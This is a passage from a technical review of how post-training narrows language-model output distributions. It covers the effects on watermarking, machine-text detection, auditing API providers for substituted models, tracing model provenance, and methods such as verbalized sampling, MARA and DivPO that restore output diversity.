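WaterMax, Giboulot and Furon's method, writes a response in chunks. For each chunk, the model produces several ordinary drafts, and the software keeps the one that scores highest on the detector's test. With nine chunks and 15 drafts of each, their theory predicts that a 512-token text will be detected 96 percent of the time at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The drafts have to differ for this to work, so the software can force them to begin with different words. WaterMax detected nearly all texts from all three models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. With one typical setting, generating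 the test texts took about 30 minutes, compared with 6 for the simpler watermarks.

But when the task was rephrasing, Fernandez and colleagues found WaterMax's signal weak at every setting they tried, perhaps because drafts that restate the same passage are too alike. *WaterSearch* (2025) also selects among candidates and reports an average gain of 4.7 points on low-entropy tasks over the watermarks it builds on.

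*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) describes a method for watermarking whole sentences by meaning. Earlier methods of this kind divide the space of sentence embeddings into green and red regions and have the model rewrite each sentence until its embedding falls in a green one. This works for stories, but all good translations of a sentence have similar embeddings, so they tend to fall in the same region. If that region is red, the output is either a bad translation or an unmarked one.

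Their method, SeqMark, first samples several likely sentences and subtracts the average of their embeddings from each. The remaining differences spread the good candidates across both colours. Detection was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of marked texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On German-to-English translation, when the unmarked texts were written by humans, SeqMark scored 77, compared with 46 for the green list and 40 for SWEET. Translation quality was almost unchanged. On news summaries, SeqMark scored 90.

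These scores still fall far short of the standard that Kirchenbauer and colleagues set. On translations, 23 percent of the texts that SeqMark flagged were written by people, so a school or publisher could not act on a single flag.

### What low entropy permits in theory

Cryptographers ask for stronger guarantees, including undetectability and robustness. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish marked from unmarked text without the key, even after many queries, and robust if it survives edits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) write in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that earlier designs tolerating edits to a constant fraction of tokens need many tokens to have entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That logarithm is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, while a fair choice between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy.

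Mazor and colleagues prove that text can be watermarked if a constant fraction of the tokens in a sufficiently long stretch each have one bit of entropy. Their watermark then survives random replacement of nearly half of the tokens, assuming that learning parity with noise, a known cryptographic problem, is hard enough. The entropy condition suits post-trained models better because most tokens can be nearly certain as long as some real choices remain. The theorem doesn't give the length of text needed for a particular model, and a short factual answer may contain too few choices for any design to work.

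This level of entropy also limits how much editing a watermark can survive. If each token is equally likely to be "Zero" or "One", changing up to half of the tokens can turn a marked sequence into any of about half of all possible sequences. A detector that recognised all of these would also flag many unmarked sequences.

An older design that Mazor and colleagues describe works with even less entropy, but only if a large block of the text stays unchanged.

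### Models that are unsuitable for rephrasing

A publisher can watermark an existing text by having a language model rephrase it and embed the watermark in its word choices. Fernandez and colleagues tested this with four families of instruction-tuned models and found Gemma 3 unsuitable because even its smallest version produced text with very low entropy, in which the watermark was almost never strongly detectable. Hu and colleagues had found that the same family was severely overconfident on exam questions, which is consistent with unusually concentrated probabilities.

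In the other families, larger models preserved the meaning better but carried weaker watermarks. This trade-off was worst for code, where a rephrased program still has to work. The researchers rephrased short Python programs with Llama models, using Aaronson's design and a high temperature of 1.4 to give the models more choice of tokens.

| Llama model | Programs that still worked | Watermarks detected in working programs |
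|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 90% | 0% |

*Detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.*

At a temperature of 1, the watermark was detectable in at most 3 percent of any model's working programs. Watermarking left nearly all of the 70-billion-parameter model's programs intact, but the watermark was not detectable at any temperature in the comparison. Detection was difficult partly because the programs were short, averaging only 80 tokens in one of the two datasets.

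### Effects on aligned behaviour

A watermark can also interfere with what post-training was meant to teach. It colours words without regard to their meaning, so it can make the first word of a refusal red and the first word of a harmful answer green.

Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses a harmful request, and it refuses with probability 0.9. With δ = 2, the chance of refusal falls to 55 percent if the refusing token is red and the complying token is green. Averaged over all colourings, it falls to 83 percent. If the model instead had a 10 percent chance of refusing a harmless request, the average would rise to 17 percent. The effect is smaller when entropy is lower, and a refusal with probability 0.99 still occurs 97.7 percent of the time on average.

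In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested the green list and Aaronson's design on instruction-tuned models. Both made answers to TruthfulQA less truthful, and the green list had the stronger effect. Effects on safety varied by model. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers. Phi-3-mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2 percent with the green list and 43.5 percent with Aaronson's design.

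The second figure for Phi-3-mini is surprising because a watermark that preserves the model's output distribution when averaged over keys can't change the average refusal rate. The shift must come from the particular keys used, from chance, or from a departure from the theory, such as reusing the same random numbers when a phrase repeats. Verma and colleagues attribute it to the watermark constraining the randomness of sampling, but repeating the test with many keys would show whether the effect is systematic.

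The proposed remedy is to sample two to four watermarked responses and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. This largely restored truthfulness and safety, and it reduced unnecessary refusals. With four samples, the watermarked models were at least as truthful as the unwatermarked ones. But picking the best of four would probably improve unwatermarked responses too, so the comparison doesn't show that resampling reverses the damage caused by watermarking.

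Resampling barely affected detection. With two samples from Llama 8B, the share of watermarked texts the detector missed went from 6.5 to 6.4 percent for the green list and from 2.5 to 3.3 percent for Aaronson's design. These tests allowed false-alarm rates of about 4 to 10 percent, far above the rate at a z-score threshold of 4.

Resampling also requires the responses to differ. Aaronson's design returns the same response every time, so Verma and colleagues had to add randomness to it, giving up its guarantee of preserving the distribution.

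## Identifying and verifying a model from its outputs

If the provider hasn't added a watermark, anyone who wants to trace a text or check a service has to rely on how often the model ordinarily produces each word or answer. Researchers use these frequencies to investigate whether a language model wrote a text, whether a service runs the model it advertises, whether a developer built one model from another, and whether a provider carried out a particular computation correctly.

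### Why low entropy can help or hinder

Suppose a service runs either model X or model Y, and both answer a certain question with "A" 99 percent of the time. In the remaining 1 percent, X answers "B" and Y answers "C". An "A" is equally likely from either model, so it gives no information about which one is running. An investigator needs about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a "B" or a "C".

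Suppose model X answers "A" 99 percent of the time and "B" otherwise, while model Y does the reverse. X is then 99 times as likely as Y to produce an "A". If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, an investigator can be 99 percent sure after one sample. With less concentrated models, say 60/40 and 40/60, each "A" favours X by 1.5 to 1, and it takes about 57 samples on average to reach the same certainty.

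Post-training can make a model easier or harder to identify, depending on whether its most common answers differ from those of other models. Asking for a metaphor about time would be a poor way to tell models apart, because models from different companies often give similar answers.

### Text of unknown origin

A likelihood-based detector judges whether a machine wrote a text by running it through a language model and averaging the log-probability of its tokens. Text sampled from a model consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, while people more often choose unlikely ones. Some detectors use each token's rank instead, so the third most likely token counts as 3 whatever its probability. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists several such scores, including a ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank from *DetectLLM*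 (2023).

Narrower distributions should make a model's text easier to detect, at least when the detector can use the model that wrote it. For example, a human writer might pick evenly among the four candidate tokens from the start of the report. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its choices have an average log-probability of −1.28 nats per token and the writer's −1.51, so the two are hard to tell apart. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the averages are −0.17 and −3.46. This arithmetic suggests that post-training makes text more detectable, but it does not measure the effect.

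The method fails when people write predictably. "The capital of France is Paris" is a likely sentence whoever wrote it. A detector also rarely has the prompt, and without it a nearly certain word can look unlikely. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, call such techniques "inexact and often unreliable" and note that they often detect only whether some language model wrote a text, not which one. An alternative, a classifier trained on a known model's writing, depends much less on entropy. Bahri and Wieting combined such a classifier with watermarks.

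### Services that may run a different model

A provider can cut costs by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Customers usually see only the model's output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for detecting such changes. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of completions could come from the same distribution.

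The test counts the positions where two completions have the same token or character. It adds the average count for pairs from the service to the average for pairs from the trusted copy, then subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. If completions match in 10 positions on average whatever their source, the result is zero. If pairs from the service match in 20 positions on average, pairs from the trusted copy in 10 and mixed pairs in 12, the result is 20 + 10 − 24 = 6. To check whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the software shuffles the labels "service" and "trusted copy" many times and recalculates the result each time.

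The test examines each position separately, so it can miss some differences. For example, it cannot distinguish a model that answers "red car" and "blue bus" equally often from one that answers "red bus" and "blue car" equally often.

With ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked versions of five instruction-tuned models. It detected the substitution of a different model more easily, with a power of 100 percent except between members of the Llama family. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar per test, and 11 failed.

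#### Temperature

A failed test doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. When the trusted copy ran at a temperature of 1 and the other copy at 0.5, the test detected a mismatch every time, even though the weights were identical. Perplexity's services failed every test, and the printed samples suggest unusually low entropy. Asked to continue a reference to a book of interviews, Perplexity's Llama gave "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988" in all three examples, while the trusted copy gave different details each time. Either a lower temperature or different weights could produce this pattern.

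Testing at a temperature near zero compares only the most likely tokens, so it can miss a change in how the model divides its probability among the others.

#### The rank test

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The customer draws 100 responses to the same prompt from the trusted copy and scores every response, including the service's, by the average logarithm of its token ranks. The test then computes the percentile of the service's score among the other 100, breaking ties at random. If the service and the trusted copy run the same model, the percentiles from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 100. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and send those prompts to the genuine model.

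Low entropy affects this test in both ways described above. If the service's response and all 100 trusted responses are identical, the random tie-breaker alone determines the percentile, which therefore carries no information. If the trusted copy always gives its most likely answer and the service always gives a different one, the service's score will be at the extreme end for prompt after prompt.

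The researchers tested instruction-tuned models at a temperature of 0.5, replacing between 0% and 100% of the responses with those of a quantized copy.

| Model, quantized to 4 bits | Chat prompts | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

*Power of the rank test, averaged over all shares of replaced responses. A test that could not detect the change would score about 0.05, its rate of false alarms.*

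On the chat prompts, Model Equality Testing scored 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21 with the same number of queries. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization in Mistral or Gemma.

#### Which prompts and models are harder to test

The rank test did best on chat prompts for all three models, perhaps because code and mathematics leave less choice of tokens. Gao and colleagues expected varied answers to make testing harder, but found no consistent difference between constrained and creative tasks. In one comparison, language mattered more. Their test detected 4-bit quantization 49 percent of the time with English Wikipedia passages and 100 percent of the time with French ones.

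Both studies found Gemma 2 the hardest model to check. Gao's test had 12 percent power to detect 4-bit quantization in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 63 to 100 percent in the seven other models. Low entropy could be the reason, since Fernandez and colleagues found that the later Gemma 3 produces text too predictable to watermark well. Alternatively, quantization may change Gemma 2 less than it changes other models. Both studies tested instruction-tuned models, so they don't show whether post-training made any of them harder to verify.

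#### Hidden instructions and tool choices

Providers often place a system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer doesn't see, before the customer's message. These instructions change the wording of the answers even when the model is genuine. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to false accusations. They kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system prompt.

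| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

*Number of genuine models that each test wrongly rejected.*

In total, Model Equality Testing gave false alarms in 67 percent of cases, the rank test in 53 percent and AgentProv in 7 percent.

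AgentProv compares models by which tools they choose rather than by their wording. A tool is outside software that a model can call, such as a calendar or an email program. Each of the 20 test tasks offers, in random order, several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. The customer runs each task 50 times on both the service and a trusted copy, then compares how often each tool was chosen. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never flagged a model as different from itself. Model Equality Testing matched this result, so AgentProv's advantage is that it avoids false alarms caused by system prompts.

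Tool choices also directly measure how post-training can change a model's identity. Three Hermes models were fine-tuned for chat with the same recipe but from different starting models, and each stayed closer to its own starting model than to the other two. Training for long reasoning had a much larger effect. One Qwen3 reasoning model was about 14 times as far from four other Qwen3 models as those four were from each other. These distances reflect changes in preference but don't show whether the choices became more concentrated.

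Of nine third-party services, AgentProv accepted seven as genuine, Model Equality Testing accepted one, and the rank test accepted two. Nobody outside the companies knows what these services were running, so the correct verdicts are unknown. Five of the nine showed signs of hidden prompts, which could explain many of the rejections. AgentProv might also have missed real changes that affect wording but not tool choice.

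A dishonest provider can escape detection by sending enough requests to the real model. AgentProv could still detect GPT-4o-mini being substituted for GPT-4o when 40 percent of requests went to GPT-4o, but not when 50 percent did.

#### An audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three popular services with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official model.

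The resellers' versions could also be much less accurate. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. Whatever its cause, a gap this large would distort any study that attributed the results to Gemini.

Lower accuracy shows that the service differs from the official one, but the cause could be unstable software rather than a substituted model. A match with another known model is stronger, though still probabilistic, evidence of substitution. The failure rate covers only three services, selected partly for their popularity, so it isn't an estimate for the whole market.

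### Models derived from other models

Open models usually come with licences, and a company may fine-tune someone else's model and present the result as its own. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this, which gives two models the same unfinished sentences and counts how often their most likely next tokens agree. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so no fixed level of agreement proves that one model descends from the other. The test therefore requires the suspected derivative to agree with its supposed parent significantly more than with every model in a control group.

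Suppose a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 60 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 45 percent. With 1,000 prompts, the gap is 6.7 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a real difference. With 50 prompts, it is 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

The researchers tested this on two collections totalling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations that the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones. With more prompts, the test found more of the real derivations, but a smaller share of those it reported were real, because it began to detect slight similarities between models that were not related by descent. This share also depended heavily on the control group, and fell below 10 percent in the more varied collection when the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls.

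The test avoids low-entropy prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model completes the same way. Nikolić and colleagues improved on this by drawing 64 candidate prompts at a time and keeping the one that best separated the known models. Average agreement between the original models fell from 33 to 6 percent, and 500 prompts then worked as well as 3,000 had before.

Once an investigator has prompts to which the models respond differently, a concentrated distribution makes identification easier. If a service only returns sampled text, the investigator has to find the most likely token by sampling. One sample is usually enough when the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01, but when the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, it takes nearly 190 samples to be 95 percent sure which token is more likely.

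#### Confident mistakes as a fingerprint

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) deliberately use concentrated answers. They group multiple-choice questions by the option a model picks and call each group a decision region. A derived model should keep most questions in the same regions as its parent. To test this, they select questions that the parent answers wrongly with high confidence, whatever the order of the options, and on which unrelated models rarely make the same mistake.

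In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model on 32 of 40 random exam questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model, did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Instruction tuning changed almost none of the base model's characteristic mistakes in this example.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Post-training might give the method more questions to choose from, because it makes confident errors more common. This is an inference from separate studies, and it holds only if other models don't make the same errors.

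#### The order of the training data

Similar answers can be misleading evidence of descent, however. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that independently trained models with similar data can resemble each other more than a parent model and its derivative do. They propose a test that uses the order of the training data instead. Language models retain text seen late in training better than text seen early, and developers normally shuffle their data at random. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the late examples from someone else's training run than to the early ones, it very likely descends from that run. Because the order is random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, even if it was trained on the same texts.

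The owner of the original model measures the suspect model's log-probability for many training examples and correlates it with the order in which the original model saw them. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and subtracting an independent model's log-probability for each text removes much of this noise. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo base models. For all but six, the chance of so strong a correlation if the models were unrelated was at most about 1 in 100 million, so the correlation evidently survives fine-tuning. The test uses the suspect's probabilities for existing text, so the suspect doesn't need to generate varied answers.

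A version of the test works on text alone. The owner repeats the last part of training, such as the final 1 percent, several times with the data in new orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these copies. This can work with a few hundred tokens. Another version needs no retraining and looks for phrases in the text that overlap with the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Both versions require a record of the training order, which outsiders rarely have.

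### Checking a particular computation

The tests for services check whether a provider's outputs look right as a group, so the provider can still choose among many plausible responses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) removes most of this freedom by fixing the random numbers used in sampling.

Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. A shared seed determines the noise, so a customer with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation. The results rarely agree exactly, because different chips and software round numbers differently, but more than 98 percent of tokens still match. When a token differs, the customer calculates

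(score + noise of the expected token) − (score + noise of the received token).

If the totals are 12.30 and 12.28, the difference of 0.02 probably comes from rounding. A difference of 3 suggests a wrong setting or a wrong model. The customer averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with that from runs known to be correct.

300 tokens were enough to distinguish runs with 4-bit quantization from correct ones almost perfectly. Gao's test used 12,500 tokens (250 completions of 50 tokens each) and had a median power of 77.4 percent, though the models and settings differed. Smaller faults took more tokens to detect. A compressed cache, which stores the model's intermediate results with fewer bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

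Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder to hide. Without it, a customer can still check the average log-probability of the tokens, but a provider can quantize the model and then adjust the temperature until that average matches the expected value. This adjustment made the average log-probability check little better than guessing, while DiFR still detected the quantization. At a temperature of zero, tokens aren't chosen randomly, so a customer can check an open model without the provider's seed.

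Matching tokens are not direct evidence of a fault, and a slightly faulty model often matches more than 95 percent of the time. If a token has a probability of 0.99, a quantized model will almost certainly choose it too. Post-training should therefore increase the number of tokens needed to find a fault. This is again an inference, because the main experiments compared correct settings with faulty ones rather than base models with post-trained ones.

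A second version of DiFR avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal activations, which differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same. It detected 4-bit quantization from only two tokens. But the provider has to compress the activations and send them with the text. The activations also show only that the right model processed the text, so a provider could produce the text some other way, run the right model over it and still pass.

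## Methods that preserve or restore diversity

Chat users can change the prompt, and programmers can usually change the temperature too. Model developers can also change the reward, the preference pairs or the training data, which takes more resources but changes the model's default behavior.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, but raising it flattens the distribution at every token, including those where only one token is correct. Suppose a story can begin in two equally good ways, and a post-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The rest of the story includes 100 tokens with only one right option, such as the second half of a name, each with a probability of 0.999. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the rarer opening from 1 percent to only 9 percent. It also lowers the probability of each fixed token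 to 0.969, so the chance of getting all 100 right falls from 90 percent to 4 percent. This calculation assumes one wrong alternative at each step, but a real vocabulary has thousands, which makes the damage worse.

Top-p sampling removes many of the errors, but it can also remove the good alternatives. In the example, a limit of 0.9 would cut the rarer opening again, because the common one already has 91 percent of the probability.

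Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for random character descriptions, and more than 10 percent of the characters were called Astrid. Raising the temperature greatly reduced the quality of the descriptions. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that higher temperatures also made stories from fine-tuned models worse and, beyond a certain point, didn't make them more varied.

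### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. Instead of one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each. The user can get stranger jokes by asking for probabilities below 0.10, and lowering this threshold increases the variety. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method along with their account of typicality bias, argue that the most likely reply depends on the kind of prompt. A request for one joke most likely returns the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution most likely returns a list that can resemble the spread the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

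Their proof assumes that the model has collapsed completely, which can't be quite right. Such a model would return the same five jokes for every request, so 30 jokes would contain only five different ones. In practice the lists vary from one request to the next.

The method was tested on many models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, it made embedding diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as asking for one answer at a time. A fairer comparison is with a plain request for five answers, since any list encourages the model not to repeat itself. Human raters compared all three:

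| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

*Average rated difference between two outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).*

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, while the probabilities produced most of the gain for poems and almost all of it for stories.

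In a test on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4 percent. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent, or two-thirds of the base model's level.

In simulated conversations about giving to charity, verbalized sampling also brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real people. GPT-4.1 with this prompt matched a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on real conversations. Models fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems written with the method averaged 36.1 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 34.3 percent when the problems were generated in plain lists and 30.6 percent when they were generated one at a time.

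Verbalized sampling has a less clear advantage over requesting a plain list when the valid answers can all be listed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model could name in up to 100 tries. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 89 percent with Llama 8B and 78 percent with GPT-4o, while a plain request for all the answers covered 92 and 93 percent. Part of this gap came from where the instructions were placed. When both methods had their instructions in the system prompt, verbalized sampling was ahead by 6 points with Llama and 1 point with GPT-4o.

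The main drawback is extra computation, since the model writes five answers even if the user needs one. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but the basic version somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Versions that had the model reason first, or continue over several turns, improved quality in the larger models.

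Another approach varies the language a model reasons in. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages raises the limit on how varied the outputs can be and makes them cover a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

### Raising the reward of good but unlikely answers

Prompts don't change the model's default behaviour. To do that, a developer might start by adjusting the KL penalty used in training. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested other divergences in DPO and found that the usual reverse KL typically satisfied preferences best but reduced diversity. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or removing the penalty in reinforcement learning can raise pass@k, but often makes training unstable or lowers first-attempt accuracy.

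MARA, short for mode anchored reward augmentation, keeps the penalty and changes the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues designed it to correct the imbalance that ordinary training preserves between equally good answers. In each batch, the algorithm finds the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

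r′(y) = R(z) + β log[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)],

while answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The less likely a good answer was at the start, the larger its bonus.

Putting r′ into the formula for the optimal policy shows why this works:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r′(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(z)/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β).

The probability of y under the reference model cancels, so every good answer ends up with the same probability as the anchor. For example, the two correct answers have initial probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. At β = 0.05, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.05 × log 9, or about 0.11. This raises its reward to 1.11 and multiplies its odds against the other answer by 9, so the two become equally likely.

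The bonus shrinks with β. At β = 0.001 it is only 0.002, which may be too small to counter the drift towards common answers during training. The bonus disappears without a KL penalty, so MARA is of little use in the many RLVR recipes that have dropped the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on the 1-or-2 task, where nearly every ordinary run of Qwen2.5-3B had collapsed. In many of the MARA runs, the model gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on general conversations, adding MARA to RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO.

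| Training | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Different answers | Reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 | 1.60 |

*Variety of meaning is measured with embeddings. A separate reward model scored the test prompts.*

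MARA raised the reward and the variety of wording, but it did not restore the variety of meaning that training had removed. The gains in the number of different answers are also uncertain, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. This pattern fits MARA's formula, which equalises the probabilities of texts, not ideas. If one good plot can be written in a thousand ways and another in ten, the first gets 99 percent of their combined probability.

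Results in drug discovery were similar. On one task, MARA found 4 percent more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they fell into fewer structurally distinct groups, 59 instead of 67.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues proposed inverse probability scaling to stop the drift towards common answers. It counts outcomes, such as final answers, instead of texts, and divides each answer's reward by its outcome's share of the group.

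Suppose 8 of 16 attempts give correct answer A, 2 give correct answer B, and 6 are wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, the average reward is 0.625, so each correct attempt is 0.375 above average. A's attempts get a total push of 3, and B's get 0.75. With the new method, each A attempt gets a reward of 1/0.5 = 2 and each B attempt gets 1/0.125 = 8. The average reward is then 2, so A's attempts get no push, B's get a total push of 12, and the wrong attempts get a downward push.

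In an idealised version of training, each outcome's probability settles in proportion to its reward, so two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 would end up at 47 and 53 percent. Proportional shares preserve variety much better than ordinary training, which turns a difference in reward into an exponential difference in probability. But they also keep mediocre answers likely. If one answer has a reward of 1.0 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the best one gets only 9 percent of the probability. The method therefore suits tasks where wrong answers get no reward.

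Each puzzle in HypoSpace has a known set of valid solutions, so researchers can measure what share of those solutions a model finds.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| With inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in the variety of correct answers, but they depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, groups of 4 attempts gave only 17.6 percent, hardly better than GRPO, because four samples give a poor estimate of how common each answer is. Results did not improve steadily with group size. With the best-performing limit on the scaling, groups of 16 gave 43.9 percent, groups of 32 gave 25.6 percent and groups of 64 gave 42.2 percent.

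The gains in drug discovery are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 high-scoring molecules with their method, while the standard method found one such molecule in 5,000 evaluations. On a task with the same name and score threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues used the standard method and found 100 such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups must have differed, and the baseline may have been unusually weak in the later one.

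The method also needs a way to tell whether two outputs are the same outcome. This is easy for a number or a molecule, but a story would need a classifier. The range of strategies can also stay narrow even when the range of answers recovers. In the grid experiment, the model visited both destinations about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each.

### Choosing unusual answers as preferred examples

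Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) uses the same loss as DPO but selects its training pairs differently. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues instead sample a pool of responses and use a margin ρ to separate good responses from bad ones. With ρ at 10 percent and rewards running from 0 to 1, responses above 0.9 count as good and those below 0.1 as bad. DivPO then trains the model to prefer the most unusual good response over the most ordinary bad one. A response can count as unusual because the model assigns it a low probability, because its words are rare in the pool, or because a judge model rates it as different.

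"Diverse Preference Optimization" (DivPO) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write character descriptions with a first name, a birthplace and a job, then generated 10,000 descriptions. Before training, 24 percent of the names, cities and jobs were distinct on average. When the model kept generating new training pairs as it learned, ordinary DPO reduced this to 8.5 percent and DivPO raised it to 54 percent, with about the same quality score. The 45.6 percent increase reported in the abstract is the difference between DPO and DivPO in percentage points, and DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's.

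The abstract also reports 74.6 percent more diversity in stories than with DPO. That figure comes from a task in which the model only listed five words for a story with a given title, and the quality score was 6.4 percent lower. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these words:

| Source of the five words | Different words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 766 | 0.161 |
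| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

With full stories at ρ = 30 percent, diversity was 15 percent higher than with DPO, while quality fell 2 percent. The diversity measures count words, so they can't show whether the stories differ in plot or structure.

### Rewarding quality and variety together

DARLING, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, addresses meaning more directly by training a classifier to judge whether two responses are meaningfully different. For each response in a group, the algorithm multiplies the quality reward by the share of the other responses that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes use the same pun and all four have a quality reward of 0.9, each of those two differs from two of the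 other three and receives 0.6, while the other two jokes keep 0.9. An unusual but terrible joke still receives almost nothing, because its low quality reward is multiplied by at most one.

Both Llama models in the table had already been through instruction tuning. The researchers trained them further on 10,000 real user prompts.

| Model and further training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing rating | Different answers out of 10 |
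|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| with DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
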